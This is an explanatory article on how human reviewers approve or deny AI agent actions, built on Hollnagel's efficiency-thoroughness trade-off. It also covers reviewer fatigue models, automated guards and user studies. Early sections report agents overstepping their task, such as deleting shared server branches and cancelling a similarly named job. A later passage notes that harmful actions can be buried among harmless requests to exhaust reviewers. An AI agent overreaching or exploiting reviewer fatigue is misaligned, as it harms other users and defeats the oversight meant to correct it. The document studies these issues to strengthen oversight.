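# The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off in human approval of AI agent actions

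## Approving agent actions and the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Before some of these actions, many agents show the user what they propose to do and wait for a yes or no. This is an approval request, and the person who answers it is the reviewer. Approval requests give people a last chance to stop a harmful action, but they also take time and attention, and a long task can require many of them.

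Safety researchers knew about this tension long before AI agents existed. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who has worked on nuclear power, aviation and health care, named it the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. In his account, people at work must divide limited time and effort between checking an activity and carrying it out, so they cannot do both to the fullest. For approvals, the practical question is what happens to the checking as requests multiply. A reviewer who ends up approving nearly everything may be tired, may have slipped into a routine, or may have learned that the agent rarely goes wrong, and the remedy depends on the cause.

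### What a thorough check involves

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of times its agents misbehaved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example adapted from that log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, which developers manage with a tool called git. Some are on the developer's own machine, and others are on a shared server where colleagues may be using them. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

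Suppose this command had reached the user as an approval request. To check it thoroughly before deciding, the user would have to read it, work out its effects, compare them with the task, and judge whether they were reversible.

A reviewer has to read everything an action will run. One line can chain several commands, and a harmless-looking command can launch a script stored in another file. Anthropic instructs its automated checker for Claude Code to treat a chain as a single action and to judge the script rather than the line that starts it. Human reviewers have to do the same, though their patience is usually more limited.

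The effects take more work to check because most of them are not visible in the command. The reviewer must list the branches or ask a colleague to find out which branches match the pattern and whether anyone still uses them.

The approver then compares the action with the task. The user wanted old branches deleted, but may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Anthropic distinguishes an action that the user authorised from one that merely relates to the user's goal. An action that goes beyond what the task called for is an overreach action, and it is hard to spot because it looks like sensible problem-solving. In another case from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. This comparison is difficult for software too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated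 checker had recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user said earlier amounted to consent.

Checking matters more when the action can't be undone. A developer can reverse an edit to a tracked file in seconds, but a branch deleted from the server may be gone for good unless a colleague has a copy. After checking this, the developer can quickly allow the action, refuse it, or tell the agent to delete only the local branches. The whole check might take several minutes for one line of text, and the agent may have its next request ready in seconds.

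### When and how people are asked

Software makers have several ways to place these checks, and the choice among them already settles part of the balance between speed and care.

Under per-action approval, every action of a given kind needs its own request. Claude Code's Manual mode comes close to this. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

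With standing rules, the user decides in advance that the agent may, for example, always run the project's tests or never touch a certain folder, and the software applies the rule from then on. Anthropic points out that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model inside it. An instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the software allows.

With auto-approve, the agent takes all actions, or a chosen class of them, without asking. One Claude Code setting lets the agent create, edit and delete files inside the working folder, and Anthropic recommends it to people who would rather review the changes in one batch afterwards than approve each edit. Reviewing afterwards works well for edits because the developer can still discard them, but it can't undo a message the agent has already sent.

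Some arrangements combine these elements. In plan mode, Claude Code investigates and writes a plan, but doesn't edit the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can then approve each edit or let the agent proceed. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode by default. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software prompts the user. Sending an action to a person for a decision, instead of allowing or blocking it automatically, is called escalation.

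Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has similar options. A sandbox limits what the agent is technically able to do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask. The policies range from asking before any command outside a trusted set to never asking, and users can also pass eligible requests to a reviewer agent. A careless approval does less harm when the sandbox keeps the agent from reaching anything valuable.

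### Hollnagel's principle

In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), Hollnagel argued that people at work adjust what they do to the conditions they meet, that they usually give up some thoroughness for efficiency in doing so, and that this is normal. He had posted an overview of the idea by January 2006, when Vinson (2006) commented on it in *Failures and ETTO*.

In *The ETTO Principle*, a set of slides on air traffic management that shares the book's title, Hollnagel (2013) stated that people and organisations practically always trade the time and effort they spend preparing an activity against the time, effort and materials they spend doing it, so nobody can maximise both efficiency and thoroughness at once. Efficiency matters more when the priority is output, and thoroughness matters more when it is safety and quality. Hollnagel added that an activity cannot be expected to succeed without a minimum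 of each, a condition that summaries tend to omit.

*Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (Hounsgaard, 2018), a presentation from a Danish centre for health-care quality, defines thoroughness and efficiency for people who analyse workflows. Being thorough means carrying out an activity only when one is confident that the conditions for success exist and that nothing unwanted will follow. Being efficient means using just enough resources, including time, money and mental effort, to get a result that others will accept.

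For approvals, the minimum of thoroughness rules out approving an action without looking at it. The minimum of efficiency is easier to forget, but a reviewer who traced every consequence of every command would get very little done, even though very little damage would get through, and would soon switch the requests off or do the work by hand.

People lean towards efficiency for ordinary reasons. Baxter, in *Resilience Engineering*, lists scarce time, a preference for the least effort, the wish to keep something in reserve for surprises, and pressure from colleagues and employers. Small savings also add up. One of Hollnagel's slides compares the standard radio phrase for an approaching aircraft with the clipped version that controllers used, which was about 1.7 seconds shorter. With fifty arrivals an hour and some fourteen transmissions for each, saving even one second per transmission frees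 about eleven minutes in every hour. A reviewer who skims approval requests instead of reading them saves time in the same way.

However, the controller who shortens the phrase also speaks it, whereas the reviewer of an agent prepares an action that something else will carry out. Hollnagel's extended control model covers this sort of work. It describes people and machines as steering a process together on four layers: targeting sets the goals, monitoring checks whether the plan is holding and revises it, regulating carries out the plan's steps, and tracking is the direct handling of the controls. Approval belongs at the monitoring layer, while the agent does the regulating and tracking. But an approval request shows the reviewer only a single control movement, even though the reviewer must judge the course of the whole task. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues used the model to analyse airline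 crews in a simulator in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*. The crews whom experts rated higher tended to move often between layers. The study covered a small number of crews, but it suggests that a reviewer who never connects the single command with the larger task is missing something.

### The shortcuts and what they look like in approvals

Hollnagel described the trade-off through the things people tell themselves when they make it. Hounsgaard lists seventeen of these shortcut rules. The table gives eight in her wording, each with an example of how someone reviewing an agent's actions might apply it.

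| Shortcut rule | What the reviewer might do |
|---|---|
| "It looks fine" | Recognise the first words of a chained command and approve the whole line |
| "It is normally OK, there is no need to check" | Approve software installs unread, because none has caused trouble so far |
| "It has been checked earlier by someone else" | Approve a step because a colleague accepted the agent's plan |
| "It will be checked later by someone else" | Let an edit through because another developer will review the code before release |
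| "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y" | Take a deletion on the shared server for a deletion on the local machine |
| "Doing it this way is much quicker" | Write a standing rule that lets the agent run any Python script |
| "We must get this done" | Approve whatever stands between the agent and tomorrow's demonstration |
| "I am not an expert on this, so I will let you decide" | Approve an unfamiliar database command because the agent's explanation sounds right |

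The rule allowing Python scripts makes the shortcut permanent. A Python script can do nearly anything that the user's account can do, so a single approval covers thousands of later actions. Anthropic says that many users set up such blanket rules, and auto mode suspends them because they would otherwise let the most dangerous commands bypass its checker.

Hounsgaard's cases show how such rules depend on one another. General practitioners were supposed to read the full text of a patient's CT-scan result. One read only the headings, because this normally worked and saved time for other patients, and expected the heading to mention every finding that needed action. The hospital staff followed their agreed procedure and put only the main finding on the suspected cancer in the heading, leaving out incidental findings. Physicians at the spine centre had to assess all referrals on the day they came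 in. They normally looked at the referral letter and the patient's age but not the scan, because the hospital and the practitioner had both already checked it. Each had a decent reason, but their combined practices meant that everyone could miss an incidental finding.

A user supervising an agent alone can also skimp on each check by relying on the others. They accept the plan quickly because they will see the individual commands, then approve the commands with little scrutiny because they accepted the plan, and count on the tests to catch the rest. A deletion on a shared server then goes through unchecked if the plan never mentioned the server and no test covers it.

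### Why "human error" explains little

Hollnagel's best-known example comes from a 1931 book on industrial safety. A saw operator lost his thumb when he pushed a board past the blade with his fingers instead of the push stick his employer had provided. He said he had always done it this way. At about twenty boards a day over three months, he had done it more than 1,500 times without injury.

The operator acted on the day of the accident as he had on every other day, so nothing special in his conduct caused it. Hollnagel claims more generally that failures come from the same processes as successes, so human error needs no separate theory. He observed that people are told to be both efficient and thorough, which in practice means that they should have been thorough whenever efficiency was, in hindsight, the wrong choice.

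If the user approves the branch deletion without reading it and a colleague loses a week's work, whoever writes the incident report will probably note that the user did not read the command. But the user very likely did not read the previous two hundred commands either, and nothing went wrong. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so a great many approvals that turned out well could also have been given without reading. Inattention cannot by itself explain why this approval led to a loss.

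It is more useful to ask what the reviewer had in front of them. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009), a review of the book for hospital staff, retells the case of a farmer who received chemotherapy for stomach cancer when he had a lymphoma. The laboratory's final diagnosis was in small type on the second page of the report, while the mistaken clinical diagnosis was in large type on the first. The oncologist had 35 other patients on the day of the farmer's first visit. A long command in an approval request can similarly make the decisive part easy to miss.

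Hollnagel said that making the trade-off is never wrong in itself. This is a fair warning against blame in hindsight, but it does not excuse every shortcut, because some shortcuts put more at risk than others, and a reviewer can often know this beforehand. Approving deletions without checking them is riskier than approving file reads without checking them, even if both have gone well 1,500 times.

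### Can the principle be wrong?

A reader may suspect that the efficiency-thoroughness principle fits every outcome and so can't predict any of them. If a reviewer approves an action quickly and nothing breaks, the trade-off can be said to have worked. If something breaks, the failure can be blamed on too much efficiency, and if the reviewer reads everything and misses the deadline, the delay can be blamed on too much thoroughness.

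Hollnagel has made the same complaint about a rival concept. In *Human factors and folk models*, he and Sidney Dekker criticized "complacency", a common name for people's failure to monitor automation closely. They called it a folk model because it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large notion into measurable parts, no observation can refute it, and people stretch it to situations it wasn't meant for. The criticism applies to the trade-off principle whenever someone uses it to explain an accident afterwards. It also applies to "approval fatigue", since someone who blames a bad approval on it is saying little more than that the reviewer had seen many requests before and was not paying attention.

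Even sympathetic readers have reservations about the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off principle. Baxter describes it more as an umbrella for much similar earlier work than as a new principle. Patient Safety Solutions called it "a great concept looking for a useful application" and thought it would be most useful in design, where one can predict how people will respond before a process goes live.

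Approvals are a good place to test this trade-off because software can record much of what happens. A test needs a measure of checking effort, such as how long a request stays on the screen or whether the reviewer opens the full command. It also needs a count of misses, which are unacceptable actions that the reviewer approves. To count them, someone has to plant such actions or label them independently. The reviewer's workload also has to vary, and preferably an experimenter should vary it, since busy reviewers may also be working on different tasks from less busy ones.

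The principle can be tested by making requests arrive faster while keeping the total review time fixed. If it holds, effort per request should fall and misses should rise. If effort falls but misses don't rise, the reviewers were checking more than they needed to or have found an easier method that works just as well. If misses rise but effort stays the same, the trade-off is the wrong explanation, and the cause may be poorer attention or harder requests. The experimenter must fix the total time in advance. Otherwise, reviewers can keep up their checking by taking time from other work, and a defender of the principle can always claim that the trade-off happened there.

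The record should also include false alarms, in which the reviewer stops or questions an acceptable action, because a reviewer who refuses more requests will miss fewer unacceptable ones without checking any better. Prevalence, the share of requests that are unacceptable, has to stay the same under light and heavy load. The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are checking, because it rises when they stop looking and also when the agent stops proposing bad actions.

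Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command during a coding session. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This decline is consistent with the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. But Anthropic, which was arguing for its automated alternative, gave no measure of how much effort testers put into checking, and the number of earlier prompts doesn't show whether the decline came from a shortage of time, boredom or habit.

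### Rubber-stamping, fatigue, habituation and trust

That last difficulty is a reason to keep several terms apart that people often use as if they meant the same.

Rubber-stamping means approving a request, for whatever reason, without examining it in a way that could have led to a refusal. Speed is a poor guide to whether a reviewer has done this. A developer who takes half a second to approve a command that lists the files in a folder may well have examined it, because there was nothing more to check. Someone who stares for a minute at a database command they do not understand and then approves it has rubber-stamped it.

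Approval fatigue is a drop in reviewers' attention to approval requests as they handle more of them. The cause could be tiredness, as the name suggests, or a learned routine. If reviewers are tired, their other work should suffer too, and a break should help.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence, and it does not require tiredness. A rested reviewer may click through a dialog because the same box has appeared five hundred times and nothing ever followed. A prompt that looks different should bring some of the response back. A break may do so as well, since habituated responses partly recover with time, so improvement after a break is weaker evidence that the reviewer was tired.

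Trust calibration means matching the amount of checking to how reliable the agent has been. It is the only one of the four that may be good practice. A reviewer checks less where the agent has a good record and keeps checking where it has a bad one or none. The amount of checking should depend on the agent's performance rather than the number of prompts, and it should increase again after a serious mistake or when a new model takes over.

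Habituation and justified trust are hard to separate in everyday work, because a long run of harmless requests both dulls the reviewer's response to the prompt and gives them a good reason to trust the agent. A reviewer who has stopped checking still seems to be gathering evidence that the agent is reliable, but the record now omits any fault that has not yet caused a noticeable problem.

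## Models of a reviewer with limited time and attention

Suppose an agent makes 300 approval requests in a day. A reviewer who gives each one 8 seconds spends 40 minutes on them, and one who gives each a minute spends five hours. Few people could spare that much time and still do their own work, and some requests, such as the branch deletion, could take several minutes to check properly.

A reviewer with one hour has 12 seconds per request if there are 300 requests, and 6 seconds if there are 600. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), review work grows in proportion to the number of actions when every action gets the same depth of review. As requests increase, the reviewer must therefore make shallower checks, leave some requests without a full check, or let other work suffer. Whether a shallower check is a mistake depends on what a deeper one would have achieved.

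### When a longer check pays

A longer check always costs time and only occasionally prevents a loss. On average, it pays when

chance that the action is harmful × loss if it goes through × gain in detection > extra time.

The gain in detection is how much more likely the longer check is to catch a harmful action. The loss has to be in the same unit as the checking time, such as hours of repair work.

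Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 200 is harmful, and that a two-second glance catches 20% of harmful actions while a one-minute check catches 80%. If a harmful action takes 4 hours to repair, the longer check saves an average of 1/200 × 14,400 seconds × (0.8 − 0.2), or about 43 seconds of repair time per action reviewed. That is less than the 58 extra seconds the check takes, so glancing is the better policy. If the repair takes 40 hours, the check saves an average of 432 seconds and is the better policy. The two policies break even when a repair takes roughly 5 hours and 20 minutes.

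The day's 300 requests contain 1.5 harmful actions on average. Reading each request for a minute takes 4 hours and 50 minutes longer in total than glancing at each, and catches 0.9 more harmful actions.

But requests don't all carry the same risk, and this changes the answer a good deal. Suppose 30 of the 300 are deletions and similar commands with a 1 in 25 chance of harm, while the other 270 each have a 1 in 900 chance. The expected number of harmful actions is still 1.5. With a 4-hour loss, the longer check is worth almost six minutes on a risky request and less than ten seconds on a safe one. A reviewer who reads only the 30 risky requests in full spends an extra 29 minutes and gets four fifths of the benefit of reading everything. A reviewer who went by the average risk would only have glanced at all 300. Reading selectively works only if the reviewer can tell from a glance which requests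 are risky, and a deletion hidden in a script does not look risky.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derived a rule of this kind for people who check AI output. The reviewer forms a quick impression of each output's risk, approves everything below a threshold, and spends effort on the rest that grows with the logarithm of the risk. The threshold equals the value of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the effectiveness of review and the loss from a missed error. A reviewer should therefore check more outputs when missed errors do more damage or errors are easier to find, and fewer when the reviewer's time is more valuable.

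Each minute spent on one output delays all the others in the queue, so as the queue gets longer, the threshold for checking rises and more outputs pass unread. In one numerical example, Bartolucci and Vivo increased only the share of risky drafts. The queue became more congested and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer now passed drafts with a 25% chance of error without reading them. The reviewer checks less just when more drafts need checking. This is a sensible response to a shortage of time, and doesn't depend on fatigue or bias.

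In their queue, waiting times also grow without limit if work arrives as fast as the team can handle it, and they get long well before that point. With everything else equal, work waits nine times as long for a team that is busy 90% of the time as for one that is busy half the time. This part of the model suits a team that reviews finished changes while the agents carry on working. It suits per-action approval less well, because an agent that is waiting for an answer can't send more requests, so someone who runs five agents never has more than five requests waiting. The pressure then comes from idle agents, and a reviewer can relieve it in the same way, by checking less.

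### Losses that fall on others and chances that reviewers misjudge

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers bear the loss themselves and know how likely it is. Often neither is true.

If the reviewer in the 40-hour loss example would do only 4 hours of the repair work and colleagues would do the other 36, the longer check would save the reviewer an expected 43 seconds of repair work per request. That is less time than the check takes, so the reviewer skips it. Over 300 requests, skipping it saves the reviewer 4 hours and 50 minutes of reading and adds an expected 3.6 hours of repair work, a net saving of more than an hour. It also adds more than 32 hours of expected repair work for their colleagues.

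*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this gap between the worker's interest and the institution's. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to verify the result, weighing their own benefit from success against their own effort. The institution has its own benefits and losses, so even an unbiased worker can gain from handing over a task when the institution loses by it. The worker's choice can also change abruptly. A very small difference in how well someone verifies can separate a person who delegates and checks from one who delegates without checking, or who does the job by hand. If approvals work the same way, a reviewer might read most requests one week and turn on auto-approve the next, after only a slight change in the agent or the workload.

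Underestimating the risk can have the same effect. A reviewer who would bear the whole 40-hour loss might believe that one action in 2,000 is harmful when the true figure is one in 200. This reviewer also values the longer check at 43 seconds and skips it.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated the time lost to such mistakes. The model treats checking as a search, in which the chance that an existing defect is still undiscovered shrinks exponentially with checking time. In Lijo's main example, finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it loses 10 hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI system gets more than about 0.85% of its drafts wrong. Above that rate, the best checking time is 5 minutes multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to 0.85%.

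Suppose the worker thinks the system is ten times as reliable as it is, and its true error rate is above 8.5%. The worker spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the additional errors. Thinking the system is ten times less reliable than it is loses the worker about 7 minutes. The loss from too much trust is almost five times as large as the loss from too little, and people miss this partly because they see the time saved before the losses appear.

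Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, which checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt stated the drafter's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, and in none when they had the true rate. But the reviewers were language models with the costs stated in their prompts, and they tended to check everything or nothing, where the formula calls for a gradual change. The test supports the claim that over-trust makes work faster and worse, but it can't show how people behave.

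### Reviewers with a limit and reviewers who tire

In all these models, a second of checking is as useful at the end of the day as at the beginning. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, had already modelled a person responding to an automated alarm, such as one on a flight deck or in a power plant's control room, as a signal detector. More recent work on "learning to defer" trains software to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Two of these systems drop the assumption that the person is always available and equally good.

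*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) sets a hard limit on how many cases each person can review per batch. Its system, DeCCaF, divides alerts about possibly fraudulent bank-account applications between an automated classifier and nine analysts. It estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a particular case correctly, then looks for the division of all the cases that minimizes the cost of errors within those limits. In the main setting, missing a fraud cost about 18 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. Averaged over six settings, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% compared with simpler methods. The analysts were simulated, and their errors depended on the case, so their accuracy did not decline as they reviewed more cases.

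*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer whose accuracy changes with workload. In its system, FALCON, accuracy rises during a short warm-up, peaks, and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. Each case sent to the person adds one to their workload, cases the AI handles add nothing, and the workload returns to zero between sessions. Handing over an easy case now can therefore make the person less accurate when a hard one arrives, so it can be better to let the AI handle the easy case.

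FALCON outperformed methods that assume a person's performance stays constant on all four image sets tested. On the largest set, its accuracy averaged 74.0% across all ways of splitting the work, compared with 71.0% for the best of the other methods. But when the simulated person hardly tired, splitting the work was no better than leaving it all to one party.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated the people in their study. For comparison with real people, they used a published curve for radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' recall, roughly the share of suspicious cases they picked out, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. In the harshest simulated setting, accuracy dropped from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases.

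### Turan's model of approvals

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies two existing ideas to AI agents: that reviewers tire and that some errors are worse than others. A program called a guard gives each action the agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold, and escalates the rest to a person. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model scores the ambiguous ones.

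The whole study rests on 125 actions, which Turan labelled alone: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a software package, and 23 disguised or hostile ones, such as an encoded deletion command. Another 16 look or sound alarming, but 12 of those are harmless. Two thirds of the actions count as dangerous, meaning that the guard should not have let them through by itself. That share must be far higher than what a developer meets on an ordinary day.

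Turan assigned a cost to each combination of label and decision:

| Label | Guard allows the action | Guard escalates the action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties, an action should go to the reviewer once the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 1 in 50. As this threshold suggests, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything. The guard could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too. A stronger language model improved the guard's scoring only modestly. However, this part of the analysis assumes a perfect reviewer, and the 50 to 1 ratio is Turan's own choice.

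The labels are also open to dispute. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the same actions as each. The three sets of labels agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. This makes it plausible that many actions have no single right label, but it doesn't show how much real developers would disagree.

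For the tiring reviewer, Turan used the formula

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C)).

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, l is how many requests they have handled, and C is how many they can handle before r starts to fall. After that, r falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

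A dangerous action can now get through in two ways. The guard may allow it, or the guard may escalate it to a reviewer who is too worn out to notice. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. Turan varied the threshold and found that the safest share to escalate was below 100% for all three values of C:

| Requests before reliability falls (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
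|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At C = 25, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions lets through 57% of the dangerous ones. If the guard sends the reviewer only 80 actions, 42% of the dangerous ones get through, including some the reviewer never saw. A reviewer with more stamina does much better under either policy, but partial escalation still works better.

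The model's result follows from the assumption that the reviewer becomes less reliable. Turan openly calls this an assumption, and nobody measured it. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas the paid testers in Anthropic's study blocked only about 17% of planted commands even early in a session. The modeled reviewer takes no breaks, and reviewing a request to list files is as tiring as reviewing a request to change a production database.

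### When asking less often is safer

The rate at which reliability falls matters a lot. Turan's reviewer loses 80 percentage points over 40 requests, while the radiologists lost 12 over 100 readings. Approving commands differs from reading mammograms, so neither rate necessarily holds for agents. Still, if the reliability of Turan's reviewer with C = 25 fell as slowly as the radiologists' did, and the dangerous actions were evenly spread, escalating everything would let through only about 5% of them. Partial escalation would then have to let through less than 5% to do better, which this guard could hardly manage, since it had to escalate nearly everything to avoid missing dangerous actions itself.

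The order of the requests also matters. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the list, the original formula implies that about 52% of them are let through at full escalation with C = 25. Turan's figure of 57% is higher, probably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the list.

Reviewer fatigue alone does not make it safer to ask less. If a guard picks at random which actions to escalate, and the dangerous ones are again evenly spread, every additional request gives the reviewer at least a 20% chance of catching something that would otherwise have gone through. Escalating everything is therefore best, however tired the reviewer gets. Asking less helps only if the guard is better than chance at leaving out harmless actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a similar result from another simulation, in which each prompt in a ten-task session made the next approval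 more likely. The ranking of the approval policies changed with the assumed strength of fatigue, and fewer prompts helped only when the remaining ones mattered.

The guard helps by leaving some requests out, because a false alarm does more harm than the momentary annoyance counted in Turan's table. While reliability is falling, each false alarm lowers the chance of catching a later dangerous action by two percentage points. If missing that action carries a penalty of 50, this adds 1 to the false alarm's own penalty of 1. With two such actions still to come, the total is 3. Someone who wants a harmful action approved can also exploit this by burying it among harmless requests that wear the reviewer out.

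Even an accurate guard produces many false alarms when harmless actions are very common. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 harmless actions and 10,000 in a million. To extend the earlier illustration, suppose that 50 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and that a guard with this false-alarm rate catches 80% of the harmful ones. The reviewer gets about 140 requests, 40 of them harmful. Most are still false alarms, but the chance that a reviewed action is harmful has risen from 1 in 200 to more than 1 in 4, so a one-minute check is easily worthwhile even if a harmful action causes only a 4-hour loss. The other ten harmful actions never reach the reviewer. Tests are needed to show whether automated classifiers for approvals come close to these figures.

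An organisation would also need to know its own reviewers' capacity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer, risk level and time period, and tracking approvals per hour, time per request and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, it recommends slowing the system down, pausing less important agents, or bringing in more reviewers. Of the three metrics, only the share of planted errors caught shows directly whether reliability has fallen.

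### What tiredness, routine and trust each predict

In Turan's formula, reliability falls with each request past C, but the formula doesn't specify why. The reviewer could be tired, or could be rested but have fallen into a routine. The value-of-checking calculation is more useful for distinguishing between possible explanations, because tiredness, routine and trust each affect a different part of it.

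Time pressure can reduce checking on its own, because it leaves reviewers less time to spare for each request. If time pressure is the cause, checking should fall when requests pile up and recover once the backlog clears, even if the reviewer hasn't rested. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and not because they trust the agent more. To separate the explanations other than time pressure, an experiment has to hold the pace of requests constant.

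Tired reviewers catch fewer problems in the same amount of time. They may spend less time on a request because they skim, or more because they reread lines, so a clearer sign of tiredness is a rise in missed problems on requests that got the usual amount of time. Performance should decline with total hours worked, including hours spent on work unrelated to the agent. Approvals will probably rise, since letting the agent continue is usually easier than working out what is wrong, but tired reviewers could refuse more often if refusing were easier.

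A reviewer who has learned a routine stops making the calculation. Time per request should fall towards the minimum needed to recognise the approval box and press the button, and it should fall as much for a deletion as for a file listing if the two requests look alike. The drop depends on the number of uneventful requests rather than the hours worked, and any attention that a break restores should fade again after a few more identical prompts.

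Trust calibration changes a reviewer's estimate of how likely harm is. In the formulas of Lijo and Bartolucci and Vivo, a well-informed reviewer checks less as that estimate falls, but keeps checking where the possible loss is large. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of how people review code written by agents, instead counts a fall in reviewers' effort as evidence against trust calibration, reasoning that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as deeply. That would be odd for a reviewer with limited time. The study allows that some of the reduction may be rational, and how much is the main open question.

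A worker's miss rate can rise even when the worker spends the best amount of time on each check. In Lijo's example, suppose that the AI system's error rate falls from 8.5% to 1.7%. The best checking time then falls from 11.5 minutes to 3.5, and the share of defects that the worker misses rises from 10% to 50%. Because defects are now one-fifth as common, 0.85% of all tasks still go out with a defect. An experimenter who planted faults in this worker's tasks would see the miss rate rise and might conclude that the worker had become careless.

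If the agent was reliable all along and the reviewer only gradually learns this, the number of harmful actions that get through will rise at first, but it should level off once saving more time is no longer worth the risk. There is no such limit when the reviewer checks less because of tiredness or routine.

| Explanation | Approvals | Checking effort | Misses | After a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
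| Tiredness | Rise with hours worked, if approving is the easier response | Less effective per second; time may fall or rise | Rise even at the same time per request | Most of the decline disappears |
| Learned routine | Rise with the number of similar, uneventful prompts | Falls to the time needed to recognise and click, whatever the stakes | Rise most for harmful actions that look familiar | Partial recovery that soon fades |
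| Trust calibration | Rise with the agent's checked record | Falls where the record is good and the loss small | Rise as a share of harmful actions, but level off per request | No change |

How quickly checking declines is another clue, because a reviewer who starts with no opinion of the agent needs many checks to justify trusting it. Lijo points to a standard statistical rule that it takes roughly 3/q clean checks in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below q. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 200 is harmful, the reviewer must properly check about 600 requests and find them all harmless. After 50 they can rule out only error rates above about 6%. Requests they approved unread add almost no evidence. So if checking collapses within a single session, the agent's record in that session can't justify much of the drop, though the reviewer may have brought some trust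 from earlier use or from the agent's reputation.

An experimenter could therefore vary how rested the reviewers are, how the dialog looks and which agent is behind it, one at a time, while keeping the pace of requests constant. Changing the agent gives the least clean comparison, because the experimenter has to tell the reviewers about the change, and being told might also disrupt their routine.

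## Experiments in which people approve or deny agent actions

Researchers have not yet run an experiment that controls all these things. In the smaller experiments they have run, people supervise an agent for between ten minutes and about an hour. Some of the agent's actions or results should be rejected, and the researchers count how many get through. These sessions are good evidence of how well people check when they have just started, but they reveal little about how well people check at the end of a long day. One of the experiments also provides preliminary evidence on whether fewer requests lead to better decisions.

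### One simulated day under three arrangements

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day, from sorting the inbox in the morning to finishing the travel plans in the evening. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven belonged to the tasks the person had set, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget. Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, with the data, recipient or amount involved.

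Under per-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. Another 44 people worked with automated review, in which a language model had decided beforehand to allow eight of the actions and escalate the other ten. The escalated actions included all seven overreach actions, so every failure in this group was a person approving an overreach action.

The remaining 35 people set their own rules before the day began. They chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first, or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and ran without a request.

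| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests approved | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

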